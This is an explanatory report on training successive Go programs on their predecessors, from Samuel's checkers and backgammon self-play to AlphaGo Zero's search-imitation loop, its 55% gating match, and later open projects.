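# Iterated self-play after AlphaGo: training each version on its predecessor, and how far the gains go

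## The question, and what a Go program is made of

DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but before AlphaGo the best Go programs still played like good amateurs. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, recalled that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a program to beat one of the game's elite professionals.

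Someone following the match could reasonably have asked, "If AlphaGo can beat the best people, why not train an AlphaGo 2 to beat AlphaGo, then an AlphaGo 3 to beat AlphaGo 2, and carry on for as long as there are computers to run it on?" The standard to beat would then be the previous version instead of human players.

DeepMind already had a related plan, which Hassabis described to Byford of The Verge on the morning after the first game (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). AlphaGo had begun its training on records of human games, and Hassabis thought DeepMind could drop those records and let the program learn entirely from games against itself. He guessed that this would take a few months of training, and he did not expect it to produce a stronger program. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned that way and was stronger than every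 earlier version. It also had a new network design and training method, so we can't tell from its strength alone what dropping the human games contributed.

### The game

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them and make territory by surrounding empty points. White moves second and gets extra points to compensate. In DeepMind's tests White got 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie.

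Go is a two-player, zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Both players see the whole board, and there are no dice. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that every position in such a game has a definite result under perfect play by both sides. A chain of ever stronger programs therefore has an end, at least in principle, because a perfect player would win every game with whichever colour the rules favour, even against its successors.

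Nobody can compute perfect play in Go by brute force, because a position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives about 10^360 possible sequences. The same estimate for chess is about 10^123. The practical question is therefore how closely a program can learn to approximate perfect play. The rules alone determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games and get a certain result for each one without a human judge.

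### How the program chooses a move

AlphaGo combines neural networks with a search. A neural network is in effect a very large formula that turns numbers describing the board into other numbers. Training adjusts the formula until its outputs fit a set of examples.

The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played. Silver and colleagues first trained theirs on 30 million positions from games between people on an online Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. The program uses the policy network to narrow its search to likely moves, and the value network to judge positions without playing every line out to the end.

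Tree search combines the two. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations from the current position. In each simulation, the program follows one line of play through the tree of possible continuations, picking the move with the highest score at every step. A move's score is its average evaluation so far plus a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already gone through it. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program evaluates it and updates the averages of all the moves that led there with the result.

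An example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose evaluations run from −1 (lost) to +1 (won), and the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1.

- Neither move has an evaluation yet, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.1. The first simulation follows A.
- The value network rates the resulting position at −0.3. A now scores −0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0, while B still scores 0.1, so the second simulation tries B.
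- B comes back at +0.4 and now scores 0.4 + 0.1/2 = 0.45. The next simulations go to B as well, for as long as its average holds up.

In the full formula the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of simulations, so the search keeps returning to A now and then. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred the visit count to the average evaluation because a few stray evaluations distort it less. (The 2016 program also mixed in the results of fast, rough playouts to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero does without them, and it merges the policy and value networks into one.)

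In the example, the search settled on a different move from the one the policy network favored. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that the moves chosen by search are usually much stronger than those the network proposes on its own. Much of what follows depends on this difference in strength.

Self-play means training a program on games that it plays against itself or against earlier versions of itself. One attraction is the supply of games. When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on human games, it memorised the outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it had not seen. When they trained it instead on 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that the policy network played against itself, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

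### Three ways to make an AlphaGo 2

"Train a new version to beat the old one" could describe at least three different procedures. The rest of this report uses the labels below for them. In each label, "predecessor" means the version immediately before the one in training or under test.

Procedure (a), the literal reading, trains a new agent to win against a frozen predecessor. The predecessor stops learning, and training adjusts the new agent to maximise its probability of beating that one opponent. Once the new agent wins reliably, it becomes the next frozen opponent. Playing a frozen opponent makes Go more like a puzzle, because the opponent's habits are as fixed as the rules. A trick that works only against those habits earns the same reward as sound play. The reward also becomes less informative as the new agent wins more often, and if it wins every game, the reward gives it no information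 about which of its moves were good.

(a) also raises the practical question of whether the opponent should be the policy network alone or the whole program with its search. In one stage of training the 2016 program, Silver and colleagues had policy networks play about 1.28 million games in a day on 50 graphics processors, with no search on either side. Their tournaments between complete programs allowed five seconds a move. At that pace, with 150 moves to a game, the same number of games would take a single machine about thirty years. Many machines can share the work, and the search can be made shorter, but training to beat the whole program still takes far more computation than training to beat its policy network.

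Procedure (b) trains a new network on games and search results that the predecessor produced. The predecessor plays with its search switched on, and the program records each position, the moves that the search favoured and the eventual winner. The new network learns to reproduce those records and is not rewarded for beating an opponent. It improves because of the gap described above. It learns to propose, without searching, moves that the old network found only by searching, and a new search can then start from better proposals. If searching added nothing to the network's first guess, (b) would produce little more than a copy. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, explained in May 2017 that the team worked this way because AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available, as Okun reported for the American Go E-Journal.

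Procedure (c) is to rerun the whole method from scratch with more computation. The new program may have a larger network or a longer training run, and it learns nothing from the old one. DeepMind did almost exactly this with AlphaGo Zero. After a three-day run, it started again from random play with a network twice as deep and trained it for 40 days. The one small exception Silver and colleagues mention is that they used the network from the shorter run to tune the search settings for the longer one.

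Any of these procedures could yield an AlphaGo 2 that beats AlphaGo, so the match result alone does not show which one was used. The distinction matters for the original question because the old version helps produce the new one under (a) and (b), but is only a benchmark under (c), where a win shows the effect of a bigger budget.

### Measuring strength

Go players traditionally measure a difference in strength by the number of handicap stones, extra stones the weaker player places before the game starts, needed to make the contest even. Handicaps are useful when one side wins nearly every even game, because it is hard to tell from a win rate near 100% how large the difference is. In the 2016 tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 even games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against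 Zen, the two leading commercial programs of the time.

Researchers mostly use the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In general a draw counts as half a win, but with 7.5 compensation points there are no draws, and the expected score in Go is just the probability of winning. A gap of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. Run backwards, the formula turns a score of 55% into a gap of about 35 points. (Both DeepMind papers print the formula with the exponential function where the powers of ten should be, which would make 200 points worth only 62%. The percentages in their captions fit the version given here.)

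On this scale, Silver and colleagues rated the full 2016 program at 2,890 and its policy network, playing without search, at 1,517. By the formula, the network alone should win about one game in 2,700 against the full program.

It also shows the appeal of a chain of versions, in which small gains can add up to a large one if strength is a single quantity. Suppose each new version beats its predecessor in only 55% of games, the margin that a new network had to exceed in AlphaGo Zero's training before it could take over. Twenty such steps add up to roughly 700 points, and the formula then predicts that the last version beats the first in 98% of games. But if strength is non-transitive, so that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, the last version may not beat the first at all reliably, even though each version beat its predecessor.

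### The versions of AlphaGo

Four versions come up repeatedly, and DeepMind named the first two after the people they beat:

- AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015.
- AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.
- AlphaGo Master won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals around the New Year of 2017, and beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 that May.
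- AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games, and DeepMind tested it against the earlier versions and other programs instead of against people.

DeepMind changed the networks, the search and the hardware between versions of AlphaGo, so the versions do not form a simple chain in which each one trains to beat the last. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors and AlphaGo Lee on 48 of Google's own neural-network chips, while Master and Zero each needed only four of those chips. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute most of Zero's added power to the change of algorithm. Zero shares a training algorithm with Master but does not descend from it, since Master started from human games and Zero from random moves.

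How far a real chain could go depends on what each new version is trained to do and which opponents it trains against. It also depends on how one measures progress, because a program can improve much more against its predecessor than against other opponents.

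## Programs trained on their predecessors before AlphaGo Zero

Programmers played new versions of a game program against old ones long before computers could play Go well. The earliest clear case is the checkers program Arthur Samuel described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* in 1959. It had a frozen opponent and a rule for promoting the learner, and Samuel ran into several problems that later programs also had.

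### Samuel's Alpha and Beta

Samuel's program ran on an IBM 704. It looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and chose the move with the best score it could force against good replies. The score was a weighted sum of terms. One term, which Samuel fixed himself, was the difference in pieces, and 16 others measured features such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 such terms, and the program worked out which 16 to use, how much weight to give each, and whether a high value was good or bad.

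He first let the program learn while it played both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. What happened next depended on the result:

- If Alpha won, or stood better when play stopped, Beta took over Alpha's weights.
- If Beta won or stood better, Alpha received a black mark.
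- After a set number of black marks, usually three, the program cut the largest of Alpha's adjustable weights to zero.

Samuel thought of learning as climbing towards the highest point of a landscape with many lesser peaks. Once Alpha reaches a lesser peak, every small change makes it play worse, so it stops improving and keeps losing to Beta. Deleting its most important term moves it far enough away to start climbing somewhere else.

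Samuel's program combined the matches of procedure (a), in which a new player trains to beat a frozen predecessor, with a way of learning close to (b). The matches only decided whether Beta took over Alpha's weights. Alpha learned by comparing, at each turn, the score it had given the position one move earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favor. In this way it learned to estimate the result of a search without searching, as in (b). The only difference from (b) is that Alpha searched with its own current weights instead of learning from a predecessor's search.

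In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It won three of the first seven games, six of the next seven, then five, then only two. People's opinion of its play, however, kept improving. Samuel called it extremely poor at the start, some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable" in the third group of games, and by the end it was close to what he called a better-than-average player. Seven games are too few to prove much, but Alpha could have a losing record against Beta and still be improving, because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements and became harder to beat.

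The learning was erratic, and at least twenty different terms held the largest weight at some point. One cause was weak opposition. When the opponent blundered, Alpha's position suddenly improved, and Alpha wrongly treated its earlier score as too low. Samuel reduced how strongly it adjusted to such improvements. He also worried that Beta might adopt bad weights after one lucky win by Alpha, so he now required Alpha to win a majority of games first.

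In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against a strict comparison with the first series, because Beta now adopted new weights less often. This was partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the adoption rule for some of the games. An opponent that isn't updated is presumably easier to beat, which may explain some of Alpha's better record.

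Samuel expected Alpha's wins to become rarer as its play improved, since improvements would be harder to find. Near a peak it might even win fewer than half its games. He saw some signs of this but wanted many more games to be certain. The program also kept odd gaps in its knowledge. After 28 games it still couldn't win the ending with two kings against one in a double corner. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel thought a new kind of scoring table, combined with an improved way of learning from published games, was much better than the weighted sum. The program still could not outplay checkers masters.

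### Champion and challenger in backgammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had far more success with a simpler arrangement. His program TD-Gammon is a neural network that learns to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself (Tesauro, 1995). The current network chooses the moves for both sides, with no frozen predecessor or promotion match. Training then shifts its estimate for each position towards its estimates for later positions in the same game, and finally towards the actual result. The method is called temporal-difference learning, after the differences between earlier and later estimates.

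According to *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, the network started from random weights and reached a strong intermediate level with only a raw description of the board as input. Hand-designed input features then helped it reach master level. TD-Gammon fits neither (a) nor (b), because it trains against its current self and learns from its own estimates.

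Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of this success came from the learning method by replacing it with trial and error. Their first champion was a network with 3,980 adjustable numbers, or weights, all set to zero. In each generation, they made a copy with small random changes and had this challenger play a few games against the champion. They played the games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, to even out some of the luck. If the challenger won enough games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

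In their first attempt, a successful challenger replaced the champion completely. The networks improved quickly and then declined to mediocre play. Backgammon involves so much luck that the worse player often wins a handful of games and is promoted. Pollack and Blair called this the "Buster Douglas effect", after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990. The 5% step limits the damage from a wrong promotion, since the champion keeps most of its old behavior.

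This is a nearly pure case of (a), because a challenger changes the champion only by beating it. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Pollack and Blair's best player won about 45%, having started with no knowledge of backgammon and learned without anyone telling it which moves were good.

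Pollack and Blair expected successful challenges to become rarer as the champion improved, but the opposite happened. Networks close to a good champion mostly make the same moves, and a challenger can win by exploiting a few choices where the two differ. In the early runs, this let the champion drift. Challengers kept winning, but the champion's results against Pubeval began to falter from about generation 20,000. Pollack and Blair therefore raised the number of wins required from three games out of four to five out of six, and later to seven out of eight.

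The timing of these increases mattered a great deal. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the same timetable, only one of the new players was competitive. When they instead made each increase only after challengers had won more than 15% of recent contests, all ten players became competitive, though none was quite as good as the original.

Another of Pollack and Blair's experiments bears on whether the opponent should improve along with the learner. The champion and challenger each played the same third network with the same dice, instead of playing each other. The champion changed only if it lost all of its games and the challenger won all of its own. Pollack and Blair used their saved champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 as the third network.

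Against the weakest of the three opponents, the learner improved quickly at first, then more slowly as wins became common. Against the strongest, it improved very slowly until it began to win occasionally. A version that used the current champion as the common opponent did better than all three. Pollack and Blair explain that such an opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where a game gives the most information about which player is better. This supports the intuition behind training an AlphaGo 2 and an AlphaGo 3 on their predecessors, at least for an opponent that improves in small steps.

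They also concluded that backgammon itself and the improving opponent had contributed more to TD-Gammon's success than temporal-difference learning had. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, disagreed and tested his own networks from 1992 against Pubeval. The one closest in size to theirs won nearly 56% of its games, and one with half as many internal units won just under 51%. He estimated the difference between 56% and their 40–45% at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

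Tesauro also repeated their procedure and got no further than 41%. The weights in his copy were still tiny when progress stopped, so the network was computing little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. He suspected that random changes cannot find anything more complicated in a network of that size, but he left open whether longer training would help.

The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. A network can go from nothing to respectable play by trial and error against a predecessor, but on this evidence it gets much further with a better way of learning from each game. The dice also helped both programs by forcing the players into new positions. Pollack and Blair note that in games without dice, programs that learn by playing themselves tend to repeat the same kinds of games and leave large parts of the game unexplored. Go has no dice, so DeepMind had to introduce variety in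 other ways.

### AlphaGo Fan

AlphaGo Fan used a modified form of (a) and then something close to (b). Its first policy network learned to predict human moves, which took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of this network to win.

In each round, the copy played 128 games against an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a stored pool. The program then made the moves from its wins slightly more probable and the moves from its losses slightly less probable. The current version joined the pool every 500 rounds, or about twenty times over the 10,000 rounds. The random draw keeps the network from adapting too closely to a single opponent. Unlike (a), this procedure gives the immediate predecessor no special role.

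After a day of this training, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy network, which had learned only from human moves. That win rate corresponds to a gap of at least 240 Elo points. The new network also won 85% of its games, without running any simulations, against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

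In a separate tournament, the supervised network playing alone won 55% of its games against Pachi. Pachi ran 400,000 simulations a move there, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the network had become better at Go in general, not just at beating earlier versions of itself.

Silver and colleagues then used this stronger policy network to produce the self-play games for training the value network. In each game, the supervised network played both sides up to a randomly chosen point, and the program inserted one random legal move. The stronger network then played both sides to the end. The training set included only the position right after the random move and the game's final result. The random move and the less predictable opening gave the value network a wide range of training positions.

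This resembles (b), since one network's games became another network's training data. But the policy network played without search, so the value network learned who tends to win when a fairly weak player finishes the game against itself. There was also almost no iteration. Silver and colleagues repeated the training sequence once, using the value network's predictions to adjust the policy network's rewards. A win from a position that already looked won then counted for less than a surprising win. They report only a small improvement.

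### Why AlphaGo kept the policy it had learned from people

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search played better with the supervised policy network than with the one produced by self-play, even though the self-play network had beaten the supervised one in four games out of five. AlphaGo therefore used the supervised network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates probability on the single move that seems best.

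The search formula shows why that could matter. In a variant of the earlier example, moves A and B are scored the same way, but every look at A now gives an evaluation of −0.06.

- If the policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.1, the search tries B after three simulations of A. By then A scores −0.06 + 0.6/4 = 0.09, which is below B's 0.1.
- If the network gives A 0.95 and B only 0.01, the search tries B after 13 simulations of A.

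The same delay can arise at every position in the tree. Most deep positions receive only a few visits, so a narrow policy can keep the search from ever trying a good reply there. Giving second and third choices a reasonable probability helps a search, which can check them and discard the bad ones, but it doesn't help a policy network that plays alone.

Silver and colleagues presumed this but did not test it. Speed cannot explain the difference between the supervised and self-play networks, because the two had exactly the same structure. In other cases, a slower network can weaken the search even if it plays better on its own. In their tests, one elaborate setup of the policy network won 69% of games against the standard one when both played without search, but only 5% when both guided AlphaGo's search, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

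Training the self-play network to beat earlier versions still helped the finished program, mainly because it produced better games for the value network to learn from. A value network trained on those games worked better in the search than one trained on the supervised network's games. When Silver and colleagues removed the value network and left only the fast playouts to judge positions, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416, and the full version won 95% of games against the reduced one.

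That is a problem for building a chain out of (a), because a network can become much better at beating its predecessor and still be a worse component of the next complete program.

### AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Lee moved closer to (b). Its value network learned from fast games that the whole AlphaGo program played against itself, while AlphaGo Fan's had learned from games between policy networks, according to a 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues. DeepMind "iterated several times", which they call an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero.

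When the training games are played with search, the value network learns from stronger play. The winner of a game between strong players is a more reliable sign of who was ahead in a given position than the winner of a game between weak ones. A value network trained on stronger games therefore judges positions better, which strengthens the search and improves the next set of games. AlphaGo Fan had no such loop because the complete program never produced its training games.

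The loop covered only the value network, so AlphaGo Lee is a case of (b) for one of its two networks. It also used larger networks than AlphaGo Fan, trained for longer and played on faster hardware. DeepMind published no test that separates the effect of the repeated self-play from these other changes.

AlphaGo Master extended the loop to both networks. Okun reported from David Silver's talk in May 2017 that the policy and value networks learned from a database of games that Master's predecessors had played against themselves. According to notes from the talk, which the forum user pookpooi reposted in *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, DeepMind trained the policy network to give the same result as the whole system, did the same for the value network, and repeated the process "many times", which matches (b) in full.

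Accounts seem to conflict on whether Master learned from human data. Okun wrote that the version that beat Ke Jie had trained entirely on the self-play games of earlier versions. Silver and colleagues wrote in the 2017 paper that Master's training started with supervised learning from human data, and that Master used the same hand-designed input features and fast playouts as AlphaGo Lee.

Both statements can be true if they concern different stages of training. Most likely, human games gave the network its starting weights, and self-play games supplied all the data for the stage that Silver described in his talk. Where the two accounts differ, the paper is more reliable because it comes from the people who built the program, while Okun was summarising a talk and was imprecise elsewhere. For instance, he wrote that the value networks of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games,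 but both had learned from self-play.

The two accounts may also describe slightly different programs. The paper describes the Master that won 60 online games around the New Year, and the notes that pookpooi reposted do not make clear whether the same program played Ke Jie in May. Even if that was a later version trained only on self-play, human games would still have influenced it, because the predecessors that produced its training data had started from human play.

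## AlphaGo Zero's training loop, step by step

AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which it shares with AlphaGo Master, is a full case of procedure (b). One turn of the loop, or iteration, goes as follows:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 search simulations for each move.
2. The program stores every position from those games, along with the move probabilities that the search arrived at and the eventual winner.
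3. Training fits a new network to these records, so that it predicts both the search's probabilities and the winner from the position alone.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the program saves a copy of the new network (a checkpoint) and tests it in 400 games against the best network. A checkpoint that wins more than 55% of them becomes the best network and produces the next games.

Silver and colleagues ran the playing, training and testing side by side on different machines, so in practice the steps overlap.

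### The network and its search

The network receives the current position, the seven positions before it, and the colour of the player to move. It needs the earlier positions because the rules of Go forbid some repetitions, and the colour because only White gets compensation points. It returns 362 move probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a value v, which runs from −1 (the player to move is certain to lose) to +1 (the player to move is certain to win).

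AlphaGo Lee used two separate networks for these jobs. Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same self-play games to measure the effect of the change. Using one network for both jobs made its move predictions slightly less accurate but raised the program's strength by around 600 Elo points. A newer type of layer, which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, raised it by over 600 more. These gains are hard to reconcile with Silver and Hassabis's view that the change of algorithm made Zero so much more powerful, unless the network design counts as part of the algorithm.

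In each simulation, the search goes down the tree by choosing the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the full form of the rule from the earlier examples. Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of move a in position s, and P and N are again the network's probability and the visit count. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. The sum under the square root counts the visits to all moves b in the position, so the square root reaches 40 after 1,600 simulations.

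The search then turns its visit counts into move probabilities, written π:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

For the first 30 moves of a training game, the setting τ is 1, so π(a) is the share of simulations that went through move a, and the program picks its move at random in those proportions. After that, τ is close to zero, so the program plays the most-visited move.

The random draw is one of DeepMind's substitutes for the dice that helped the backgammon programs. Another is noise in the first step of each search, where a quarter of each move's probability comes from random numbers that favour a few moves at a time. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and its random number is 0.4, the search starts with 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.4, or about 0.10. This makes the search more likely to try the move, though it can still drop it if the evaluations are poor.

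### One position through the loop

Suppose Black is to move early in a training game, and only moves A, B and C matter. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and estimates v at 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning.

The search finds a strong reply to A, so it turns to B. Of its 1,600 simulations, 400 go through A, 1,120 through B and 80 through C, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The program samples B from π, plays on, and Black eventually wins. The record for this position consists of s, π and the result z, which is +1 because Black, the player to move, won. In the next position it is White's turn, so z is −1 in that record.

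Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. In the second, p is the network's move probabilities, and π · log p multiplies each search probability by the natural logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adds up the results. With the minus sign, this term is smallest when p equals π. In the third, θ is all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is 0.0001. This term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

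Here are the first two terms for the example, before training and after some training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| p for A, B and C | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.52, 0.08 |
| (z − v)² | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| −π · log p | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 1.90 | 1.45 |

Neither term normally falls to zero. Even a perfect copy of π would leave the second term at 0.75, because the search spread its visits over several moves. The first term stays above zero because players win some games and lose others from similar positions. If the player to move wins 60 out of 100 such games, the v that minimizes the average of this term is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

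Each training step applies this calculation to 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss.

The next time the program searches this position, B starts with a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.30. The search needs fewer simulations to settle on B and can use the rest to explore the positions that follow, where it may find something the old search missed. Its new visit counts then become the target for the next network.

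### What the network learns to do

The new network learns to imitate the predecessor's search and to predict who wins when the predecessor plays both sides. It plays against the predecessor only in the test match, and the loss does not include the result of that match. AlphaGo Zero therefore does (b), and uses a match of the kind in (a) to decide whether the new network replaces the predecessor.

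Researchers call this kind of alternation policy iteration. Each round estimates how good the current way of playing is, then replaces it with a better one. AlphaGo Zero uses its search for both steps. The search's visit counts supply the better moves, and the results of games played with the search supply the estimate.

The training targets should also help prevent the narrow policy that probably made AlphaGo Fan's self-play network a poor guide for its search. In the example above, π still gives move A a probability of 0.25, so the new network learns to keep A as an alternative for the search to check.

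Imitation can give very different results depending on what the network imitates. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, and it got 60% of them right in games it had not seen. The self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours, although after three days the self-play network predicted fewer professional moves (49% against the other network's 54%). The self-play network imitates a search that gets stronger as the network improves, whereas the human games stay the same.

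The loop depends on searches long enough to correct the network's move choices often. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a conflict between training the network to choose moves and training it to predict the winner. Short searches rarely depart far from the moves the network already favors, so it learns little about moves from them. But long searches mean fewer games, and each game provides only one result for learning to predict the winner.

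Wu's open-source Go program, KataGo, gets around this by varying the length of its searches. It searches fully on a quarter of its turns, with 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it searches quickly, with 100 simulations at first and 200 later, and doesn't use those positions for training. In Wu's tests, this worked better than several fixed search lengths.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tried a version of the scheme, but it did not carry over to chess. Chess games are shorter, so there was less to gain from finishing more of them.

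In another experiment, Braun had a controller give each position only as much search as it seemed to need. For the same average amount of search, the results were closer to those of a very deep search, but the networks trained on them were about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones. Braun suggests that the positions given little search were easy to predict, so their targets mostly repeated what the network already predicted. If so, the network gains most from positions where the search result differs from its prediction, as in the example with moves A and B.

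### The gate

The test match is called a gate. Both sides use 1,600 simulations a move and always play the most-visited move. To pass, a checkpoint must win at least 221 of the 400 games (more than 55%).

When a checkpoint fails its match, training continues from the same weights, and the next checkpoint gets its own match. The matches determine only which network produces the training games. In Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment, by contrast, a challenger that lost had no effect on the champion.

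DeepMind chose 55% so that a checkpoint would not pass on luck alone. If the two networks are equally strong, each game is like a coin toss. The checkpoint then wins 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. Winning 221 or more is about two standard deviations above the average, which happens about 2% of the time. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

| Checkpoint's true chance of winning a game | Elo difference | Chance of passing the gate |
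|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 52% | +14 | 11% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% |

The gate rarely promotes a worse network, but it also rejects most small improvements. These rejections do little harm because training continues, and several small improvements can add up until a checkpoint passes. Lucky promotions also do little harm, because an equally strong network produces equally good games and a much weaker one has almost no chance of passing.

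A match in Leela Zero, a volunteer project that rebuilt AlphaGo Zero from its published description, shows how close these decisions can be. In August 2019, a user recorded in the Go forum thread *LZ's progression* that the match had run well past its planned 400 games, though forum users weren't sure why. After 708 games the new network had won 390, or 55.08%, and passed. It won 108 of the next 215, which brought its total to 498 wins in 923 games, or 53.95%, and the listing showed a fail.

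A match can also stop as soon as the result is clear. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) ends each match once a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate lies entirely above or below 50%. If the interval shrinks to less than ten percentage points and still includes 50%, the old network stays. For two evenly matched players that takes roughly 400 games, about as many as DeepMind used, but a lopsided match ends much sooner. Checking the interval repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, which the paper accepts as precise enough for choosing which network produces games.

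Training and the gate are separate, so they can have different goals. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), the network learned to win by as many points as possible, but it passed the gate by winning 55% of 400 games, regardless of the margin.

### The size of the two runs

DeepMind ran the loop twice, each time starting from random weights. The table gives the network's depth in residual blocks, each of which contains two of the main processing layers.

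| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Iterations of 25,000 games (arithmetic) | about 196 | about 1,160 |
| Checkpoints, one per 1,000 steps (arithmetic) | about 700 | about 3,100 |

Each iteration in the table is a batch of games, which may not lead to a promotion. Silver and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints passed the gate, so we don't know how many times a new version replaced its predecessor. If all 700 checkpoints in the shorter run had been exactly as strong as the network they faced, about 14 would have passed by luck.

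At 400 games per checkpoint, the test matches would add 280,000 games to the shorter run, or about 6% of the self-play total. The 4.9 million training games would take a single machine about nine years to play, at 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game.

Training draws its positions from the latest 500,000 games, which span 20 iterations. At a steady pace, that is about seven hours of play in the three-day run and 17 hours in the 40-day run. A new network may therefore learn from games played by several earlier best networks, which helps keep the loop stable. AlphaGo Zero thus departs slightly from the strict form of (b), in which only the immediate predecessor supplies the records.

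### AlphaZero drops the gate

DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the program that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero removed the test match. It continually updates a single network and always uses the latest weights to play the next training games, whether or not they play better than the previous ones.

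"Continually" can still mean in steps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a later chess run in which the machines that play the games receive new weights after every 1,000 training steps. AlphaGo Zero saved checkpoints at the same interval, so a version without the gate promotes every checkpoint.

AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, which corresponds to about 70 Elo points. A program can therefore reach that level without each version having to beat its predecessor. We can't conclude from the match whether removing the gate helped, because DeepMind changed other things too. AlphaZero learned from 4,096 positions per step instead of 2,048, and it no longer used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a Go position's value. It also used 5,000 of Google's chips to play its training games.

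### What later projects did about the gate

Most of the open projects that followed ended up with a weaker gate than AlphaGo Zero's, or with none for ordinary updates. Leela Zero kept the original rule of 55% in 400 games. But in March 2018 its sister project for chess, Leela Chess Zero, began to promote any network no more than 50 Elo points weaker than the current one, according to a discussion on its mailing list, *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018). By the Elo formula, a score of about 43% was enough for promotion.

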